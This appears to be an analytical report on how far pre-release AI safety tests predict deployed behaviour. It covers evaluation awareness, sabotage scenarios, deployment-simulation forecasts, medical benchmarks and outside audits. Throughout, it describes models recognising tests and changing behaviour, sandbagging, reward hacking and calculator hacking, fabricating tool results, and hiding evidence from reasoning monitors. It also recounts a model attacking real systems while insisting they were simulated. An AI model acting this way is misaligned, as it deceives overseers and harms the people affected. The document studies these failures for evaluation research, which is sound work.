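The 26.8% is a poor guide to scheming tests in general. It pools fifteen datasets, and nearly all the remarks came from one large dataset about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.68%. If each dataset counted equally, the average would be about 4.5%. Eight of the fifteen contained no remarks, although the detector recognised at least 99.66% of the runs in each. In those eight, the idea of a test may never have come up while the model worked, or the model may not have written it down.

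Monitors also rated how much metagaming affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 on the scheming tests and 72.7 on the reward-hacking tests, against 0.08 in real traffic. These ratings are one model's judgment of another model's reasoning, and the researchers did not rerun the tests without the metagaming to see what changed. The ratings also do not measure whether the effect was good or bad. A model that thinks about its scorer might avoid cheating because someone could notice, or it might cheat because the scorer rewards it.

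### Realistic surroundings, suspicious tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied what lets a model recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. A second model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands. Because the open-source version of this set-up often produced implausible tools and obviously fake results, the team built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

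To separate the surroundings from the task, the team took ordinary jobs that its own staff had given to Claude Code and reran them in the imitation. It then showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The imitation had removed most of the signs in the surroundings, at least for these models and this kind of work.

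The sabotage scenarios in the same imitation still looked like tests. The models' output often included remarks that the situation was sensitive and the stakes high, more so than in the real transcripts. Better fake software can't fix this, because the task itself arouses suspicion. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion damages a test less if the same task would also arouse it in real use. That is a fair point about tasks that models already get, but many of the dangerous tasks don't come up in real use yet.

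Their results also show why a fall in unprompted remarks about being tested can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. Yet in some settings Opus was 2 to 3 points better at identifying tests when asked. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but that means little because the team couldn't see its reasoning.

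A model can also mention that it might be in a test without believing that it is. The count of such mentions includes passing and hypothetical remarks, and the models often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real.

The team confirmed no sabotage by any model, so it had no failures to compare between runs with and without signs of awareness. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the test scenarios, and staff met similar refusals twice in their own work. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 initially declined to help edit transcripts to make models under test report that they were in real use, because it objected to tricking models about their situation.

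UK AISI's follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios. None of them started sabotage. All could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, and the institute says it cannot rule out that they behaved differently as a result. However, when the institute started the models partway through another model's sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, so the ability to recognise tests evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in them.

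### From recognition to a misleading score

A model's ability to recognise tests makes its score overstate its safety only if three conditions hold. The model has to recognise the test while it is working, without being asked whether it is being tested. Recognising the test has to make it fail less often. It also has to suspect a test less often in real use, because a model that suspected one everywhere would behave equally well everywhere.

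Suppose a model takes a share *t* of test runs and a share *u* of real conversations for tests. It fails on a share *a* of the occasions that it takes for tests and a share *b* of the others. If the prompts are otherwise alike, then

failure rate in tests = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*,

failure rate in use = *u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (*t* − *u*) × (*b* − *a*).

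If either bracket is zero, the test gives the right answer. The table uses invented failure rates with recognition rates close to those measured for GPT-5.2. In every row the model fails 1% of the time when it believes a situation is real.

| Case | Tests taken for tests | Real use taken for tests | Failures when it suspects a test | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
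| Suspicion changes nothing | 99% | 5% | 1% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Better behaviour, nearly every test recognised | 99% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.96% |
| Better behaviour, a quarter of tests recognised | 27% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.76% | 1.00% |
| Better behaviour, equal suspicion in use | 27% | 27% | 0.1% | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| Worse behaviour when it suspects a test | 99% | 5% | 3% | 2.98% | 1.10% |

The test in this example understates failures almost ninefold if the model silently recognises tests as often as it can when asked, but only by about a quarter if it recognises them about as often as GPT-5.2 mentioned them on the scheming tests. The true recognition rate during a task could lie anywhere between these two rates, because models can recognise a test without writing that down.

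There is good evidence that models suspect they are being tested more often during tests than in real use, but weaker evidence that they behave better as a result. Some of the weaker evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic review of the dangers from its own models. The blogger thezvi quotes the result in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means, then gave it a coding test that invited cheating. When the instructions described this as a test of reward hacking, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that the evaluation called for honesty. Before this training, the model cheated about as often whether or not the instructions described the test that way.

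Because the researchers changed the description of the task, the experiment shows that knowing about a test can change a model's behaviour. It also shows that the same information may have little effect on a model without a strong drive to score well. However, Anthropic deliberately made the first model prone to cheating and told it about the test, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about a released model that can only suspect it is being tested.

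Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to the Risk Report, models recognised tests and altered their behaviour in some scenarios. Anthropic also accepts in the report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Anthropic still argues that this awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi replies that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if a model is dangerously misaligned.

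A small calculation supports that objection. Suppose a trustworthy model always passes a sabotage test, while a treacherous one that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass is then five times as likely from the trustworthy model. If the treacherous model recognises nine tests in ten and always passes those, its overall pass rate rises to 92%, and a pass is only 1.09 times as likely from the trustworthy model. Recognising tests would make no difference for a model that makes careless mistakes whether or not anyone is watching. A developer can therefore rely on its ordinary scores to assess carelessness but will learn very little from them about treachery.

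In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

Awareness of being tested could also distort tests of dangerous capability, where a low score is reassuring. A model that recognised such a test might underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports that Anthropic considers this possible, either because humans instruct the model to do it or because the model chooses to, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. A developer would then underestimate what the model could do for someone with bad intentions.

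### When a model takes reality for a test

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In four incidents analysed by Anthropic, Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

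Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Its analysis of the model's internal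 activity found only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

A developer should not dismiss a failed test because the model wrote that nothing in it was real. In the Mythos 5 case, the model wrote the same thing about a real system and went on attacking it. The forum post *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that a consistent tendency to do serious harm because of unreasonable beliefs should count as an alignment failure, even if each mistake is honest. That seems right for a release decision, since people suffer the same harm whether or not the mistake is honest.

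This tendency is hard to test in a simulation, because a model that says its environment is simulated is correct. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions less often, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems, because the newer models might or might not make the same statement when it is false.

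### Making tests harder to recognise

The most obvious remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. Kumari reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. The UK institute's imitation of Claude Code reduced unprompted awareness of testing in every model compared. But the subject of a sabotage scenario can still reveal that it is a test, and more capable models will probably notice smaller flaws in the simulated environment.

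Developers could also mislead themselves by trying to reduce how often a model remarks that it is being tested. In the UK institute's set-up, the model running the test could rewind a conversation when the tested model voiced suspicion and try another approach, so the final version tended to contain fewer such remarks. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may select conversations in which the model is suspicious but doesn't say so, though they expect the effect to be minor with current models. Anthropic did something similar in a set of automated audits, choosing its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never said that it was in a test. Anthropic considers the absence of such remarks far from enough to settle whether the model would act the same way outside the audit.

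Even the number of remarks a model makes about being tested can change for reasons that have little to do with awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of these remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently. A later model could just as easily make fewer remarks because its style had changed.

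Developers who replay real traffic don't need to invent a believable user. For GPT-5.2, all three measures of awareness in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. If a model misbehaved only in conversations that the detector would classify as real, it would have an opportunity in roughly one in 10,000 runs of the scheming tests. In replayed traffic, it would have one in about 95% of conversations, almost exactly the same share as in real use, so the developer could find the misbehaviour.

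Replay is harder when the model uses software, because the developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of its commands. At first, a judging model shown a real run beside a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the matching code and records of similar commands, among other aids. The researchers had refined the simulator against this kind of judge over several rounds, so a different judge might do better.

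Replayed traffic also contains only situations that users have already created. Like any test of limited size, a replay will probably miss the rarest failures, and old conversations can't show what a model would do with powers that no earlier model had. For those cases developers still need invented scenarios, which models recognise most easily as tests.

Researchers can also look for awareness inside the model. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic examines internal activity for signs of awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and has studied what happens when it suppresses them. This comes close to comparing the same model with and without suspicion, a comparison the other methods lack. If the model fails a test more often with its suspicion suppressed, recognising the test was probably improving its score. But the result depends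 on finding the right internal signal. Researchers might suppress only part of the model's awareness, or disturb something else that affects its behaviour. Outside testers usually lack the access to try this.

Anthropic also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release. Models may detect that too, since Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks they may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe. A monitor can also repeat a model's mistake about its situation. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the attack because they accepted its conclusion that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

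## How well scores before release predict behaviour after it

A developer can check a safety test by comparing its results with what the model does after release. The most detailed published comparison seems to be the deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They replayed real conversations with a new model writing the answers, forecast how often it would misbehave, and later counted the same misbehaviour in real use. They also checked how well OpenAI's challenging prompts had predicted the outcome. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes these prompts as a baseline "which we currently use for system cards and launch decisions".

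### The five steps

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
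5. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is to check whether the audit missed anything important, whether each known problem became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual rates.

Williams and colleagues applied this to four of OpenAI's "Thinking" models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. The study tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and emotional reliance, and the other nine mostly concern deception and similar faults, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample excludes users who don't share their data for training, business accounts, API use, and conversations with attached files, so the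 results may not hold for those uses.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest part of the study. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production measurements. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. The team could not have adjusted them to fit the outcome, but it finished them after users already had the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

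### Predicting a rise or a fall

The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. The study covers three launches and nine categories that have challenging prompts, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported these counts as 92% and 54%, without giving the number of cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 81% for the challenging prompts and from about 64% to nearly 100% for the simulation. The table breaks the cases down further.

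| Cases | Number | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| The same, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Rate changed less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All changes, GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| All changes, all launches | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Three of the six misses on the challenging prompts were for extremism. All four models had perfect scores on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the study counted each tie as a miss. This is partly fair, because a saturated test can't predict a change. But the changes in real use are based on very few answers. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, extremism fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 replies, or from roughly four flagged answers to two in samples of 200,000 each.

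The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI uses to compare models, can compare the two forecasting methods. In five of the 13 cases the simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. The *p*-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06. Without the extremism cases, only two such cases remain and the *p*-value is 0.5. The 13 cases also come from three launches of closely related models, so they provide less information than 13 independent cases would.

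When rates changed by less than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance. Some of those changes may have had little to do with the model. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, perhaps because of changes in user requests or the system prompt.

On GPT-5.4, the only launch with forecasts fixed in advance, the simulation and the challenging prompts each got seven of nine forecasts right. The simulation was right about all four large changes and the challenging prompts about two, but the challenging prompts did better on the small ones.

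Some individual misses are more worrying than the averages. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while failures in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while failures in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The simulation also forecast a fall, so anyone who approved GPT-5.2 based on either result would have expected fewer of these failures.

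### Predicting how often a model fails

A developer deciding on a release would also want to know the rate itself. OpenAI reports that the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because every model fabricates facts far more often than it produces extremist content. Simply copying the previous model's rates would give a high correlation too. By the published figures for GPT-5.4, copying GPT-5.2's rates also gives a median error of about 1.5.

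The next table shows failures per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories. The simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in the first three categories, and further from it in the last three.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
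| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because the rate more than tripled and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. The last row has the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which underestimated the rate by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web.

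Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* failures in *N* replies, the score is

−(*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*.

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is *p* = *K*/*N*. On average over the 20 categories, the simulation did not score better than the previous model's rates (*p*-value = 0.66).

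The simulation came closer than the old rate to the rate after release in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. It seems to detect large changes but to add errors where little has changed, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

The finding of "no overall gain" depends on one category, fabricated facts. The score gives most weight to common behaviours, and the forecast for fabricated facts was so poor that excluding it would make the total favour the simulation. After seeing the results, the team also discovered that it had registered GPT-5.2's rate for this category as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had made the simulation look better, and the corrections raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

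Another correction affected the comparison with the challenging prompts. The researchers converted scores on those prompts into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. An error had made these forecasts look worse than they were. After the correction, the simulation still did better, with a *p*-value of 0.047 instead of 0.006, but Williams and colleagues no longer count the result as confirmatory because they made the fix after seeing the outcome.

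The two worst forecasts from the challenging prompts were in categories where GPT-5.4 had a perfect score. For nonviolent wrongdoing, the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, it predicted 0.1, but the actual rate was 4.6. As the rule of three implies, a perfect score on a modest number of prompts is consistent with failure rates this high.

### Where the errors came from

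A forecast can go wrong because users have changed what they ask or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations that users had already had with it, so any remaining difference from the production rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the large errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

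The researchers suspect the 21-fold error arose because they ran the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. If so, the error is weak evidence of the method's limits. In a later test on coding work by OpenAI's own staff, failure rates in replayed GPT-5.4 sessions were about the same as in the real ones, just within the error bars. This shows that the simulation can reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting the behaviour of a new one.

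The study's use of the same graders before and after release is a weakness that is harder to fix. It means the study tests whether the simulation predicts how many bad replies the graders will flag, rather than how many the model produces. Suppose a model produces 40 hateful replies per 100,000 and the graders miss half of them both times. The forecast and the measured result will both be 20, so they will match even though the true rate is twice as high.

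For the categories involving deception, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning. It may catch a fabricated fact only because the model wrote in its reasoning that the fact was false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a lower measured rate of deception in newer models could mean that they deceive less or that their reasoning contains less evidence of deception.

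OpenAI says that in these experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The audit for unknown problems has a similar limit. It found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic, which the researchers take to mean that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only direct evidence for that assumption is that the audit, when run retrospectively, found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1.

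The simulation also covers a single reply at a time and only the kinds of conversation that people already have.

OpenAI studied its own tests using its own models and graders. It deserves credit for registering its forecasts and publishing a result unfavourable to its method. But no outside group appears to have replicated the study, and none could repeat it exactly because the conversations are private.

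### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can do something similar with public conversations. WildChat is a collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with three newer models. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time.

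In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is too wide to tell whether a new model fails twice as often as the old one, but narrow enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand replies from one that happens once in 100,000. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the real rate when tested on WildChat conversations, although the models in the original chats never did it.

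Outsiders rarely see a model's full reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also graded the replies without the reasoning. The average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

The public data works badly for tasks that involve tools. Errors in the six categories most closely tied to such work were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they provide little evidence about an agent that spends an hour editing files. This makes WildChat least useful for agents, the kind of model that developers now care about most.

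The main attraction of testing models on a shared set of conversations is that anyone can do it with models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 conversations and 15 models from four developers, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had results on Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment, and both tests ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

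The agreement is surprising, because ordinary chats about homework and recipes have little in common with Petri's invented scenarios of deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about serious misalignment. They don't know which explanation is right. They also say that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking, but it could have the same bias.

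### When tests and live use disagree

GPT-5.5 Instant's score for emotional reliance fell in simulated conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies on live traffic and said it would investigate the disparity.

The change in the simulated conversations wasn't statistically significant, so it may have been chance. It may also have been real but limited to users like those the test simulates. These simulated users are designed to be adversarial, and a weakness that appears only under such pressure would barely affect the average over all users, even if it mattered a great deal to a few of them.

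The live experiment could also have been too small to detect a real increase. OpenAI gives no figures for it, but the rates for the Thinking models indicate the rough scale. GPT-5.2 encouraged emotional reliance in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies. With 10,000 replies from each model, the experimenters would expect about one bad reply from the old model and two or three from a new model with twice the rate. They would need about 100,000 replies from each to have even a fifty-fifty chance of detecting the doubling. Dependence on a chatbot can also take weeks to develop, which a brief trial of any size would miss.

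There is no good reason to prefer the live result to the offline one without knowing how large the experiment was and how long it ran. Offline forecasts can also be wrong. For GPT-5.4, replaying ordinary traffic suggested that the rate of emotional reliance would fall slightly from the previous model, but the rate in real use rose about two and a half times.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, even though one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI describes a study of models that often reason about how their work will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what the model believes the test is measuring helps explain the gap. For example, a model that thinks it is being tested for persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

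The test's estimate of the level was wrong, but models that scored better on it still tended to do better in production. This result is more favourable to conventional tests than the 7 out of 13, and it concerns agents' actions rather than chatbots' text. OpenAI gives no numbers for it, so it's hard to say how strong the evidence is.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has a longer record of comparing test results with practice. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores brought clinical benefits. It concludes that hospitals and developers should use benchmarks only to find promising candidates, and should justify deployment with prospective studies, which set out what to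 measure and then follow the system in use.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, cite a 2025 study that found a gap of 61 percentage points between evaluation and deployment. They attribute the gap to the assumptions behind the benchmarks rather than to poor design. One assumption might be that a patient describes the symptoms clearly in one message. Researchers can test that by adding vague messages and longer conversations. Another might be that a correct answer leads to a better outcome for the patient. Their full paper, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), argues that no benchmark can settle this second kind of assumption, however well designed.

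Few test makers seem to check whether their scores predict behaviour after release. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address how their scores relate to clinical performance. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that models could score well by using shallow cues, such as the position of the right answer in the list of options. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) analysed 28 documented deployments in health care, education and software, and found that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful. Documented cases probably overrepresent notable failures, so this sample shows that the problem exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

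Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed numbers in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in six set-ups. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them. The table shows averages across the models. Its last column counts dangerous mistakes made confidently, meaning the model gave much the same answer when asked repeatedly.

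| What the model received | Accuracy | Dangerous errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinicians' notes supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same notes with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
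| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Replacing the single search with the multi-step one raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but dangerous errors also rose slightly, and confident ones rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have missed these increases and called the change an improvement. Answers that contradicted the clinicians' notes did become less common.

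Adding one distracting sentence to the notes lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised dangerous errors by about a third. A filter that passed only confident answers would still have let many dangerous ones through, because when the models were given only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on dangerous ones.

Wind and colleagues found that the set-up explained 45% of the variation in dangerous errors, and the model's family only 8%. The 45% probably overstates the effect in practice, because two of the six set-ups included notes written by people who knew the right answer. Still, the study shows that the same model can have very different error rates depending on what the product around it supplies, so a score from one set-up is weak evidence about another. None of the six set-ups involved real patients or doctors, so the study can't show how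 well a benchmark predicts clinical results.

The lesson applies only partly to the safety tests in system cards, because those tests mostly measure what a model will agree to do, while medical benchmarks mostly measure knowledge. But both use test prompts in place of real users, who may phrase things badly, leave out the important fact, or misunderstand the reply.

### What conventional tests are still good for

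OpenAI presents simulation as a complement to conventional tests and continues to use both. Conventional tests are better suited to severe but rare harms. Suppose one conversation in two million asks for help with a biological weapon, and the model helps 20% of the time. A replay of a million conversations would probably contain one such request or none, and would have about a 90% chance of showing no failure. A test with 1,000 such requests would show about 200 failures. The test doesn't measure how often people make these requests, but a 20% failure rate is clearly a serious problem even without that number.

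Developers also need invented scenarios for new abilities, such as access to people's bank accounts.

Hard prompts also produce enough failures to study. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate and in 39 of every 100,000 replies in real use. To collect 100 examples, engineers would need about 1,750 challenging prompts or more than 250,000 replies from real use. With these examples, they can see what the model gets wrong and check whether a change to its training helps. The failure rate on the prompts is nearly 150 times the rate in real use, but that hardly matters for this purpose.

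## What outside testers and auditors add

Nearly all the scores discussed so far come from companies that tested their own models. These companies chose the prompts, the grader and the version to test, and decided which results to publish. Outside testers and auditors can correct for some of these choices, and which ones depends on the kind of check they do.

### Four kinds of outside check

The simplest check is to rerun the developer's tests. If an outsider uses the same model, prompts and grader, a different score would point to a reporting error or a setting the developer left out of the system card. A matching score shows little more than that the developer reported its result correctly. If a model always fails the same 10 prompts out of 200, every rerun will give a 95% pass rate, but the failure rate across similar prompts the developer could have chosen might be anywhere from about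 2.5% to 9%. Rerunning also repeats the grader's mistakes, and a model trained on the prompts will do just as well for the outsider as for the developer.

When outsiders write new tests, the developer can't have already trained the model on those prompts or chosen to release the version that scored best on them. New tests still need a validated grader, and they may be no more like real use than the old ones. Models can also recognise them as tests, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found with its sabotage scenarios.

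A reviewer may instead read the developer's evidence, including unpublished material, and judge whether it supports the developer's conclusion. This can expose a weak inference, such as a claim of near-perfect safety based on 53 prompts. A reviewer who runs no tests won't discover a new failure, but may notice that the developer never looked for it.

An audit of procedures examines whether the developer did what it promised. The auditor might check that the company ran every required test on the version it released, and that the people who approved the release had seen the bad results. The audit could reveal that nine earlier versions had failed, which an outsider can't learn from the final score. But a company can pass this kind of audit even if its procedure is inadequate.

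The table gives a rough guide to which weaknesses each check can expose, assuming that the outsider has enough access.

| Weakness | Rerunning the tests | Running different tests | Reviewing the evidence | Auditing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported score | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Faulty grader | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Training or selection on the test | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
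| Prompts unlike real use | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Conclusion that the scores don't support | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Skipped test | No | No | Partly | Yes |

### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results together on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies tested through the developer API, and each relaxed some of its filters for the other. The results therefore describe the models and may not hold for ChatGPT or the Claude app.

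In Anthropic's main test, an AI agent built on Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 then scored the tested model's behaviour, usually with the model's identity hidden. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests when their standing instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

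GPT-4o had a perfect score for violent wrongdoing on OpenAI's standard test, so no one would have expected Anthropic's result from that test alone. Its much lower score on OpenAI's harder test fits Anthropic's finding better. The numbers can't be compared directly because the prompts, the instructions and possibly the exact version of GPT-4o differed, but an outsider with a new test had found a weakness that the saturated test missed.

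Any bias in the Claude judge towards Anthropic's own models would have counted against o3, so it can't explain o3's good result. Such bias could explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-4.1. The ranking also depended on the test. When Anthropic ran a second auditing agent 50 times on each model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models.

Anthropic had also built its test set-up for Claude. The OpenAI models had to write their tool commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues don't think this had much effect on their findings about misuse or sycophancy. They published no scores for deception or self-preservation because the auditing agent had trouble staging those scenarios and the judge had trouble following them.

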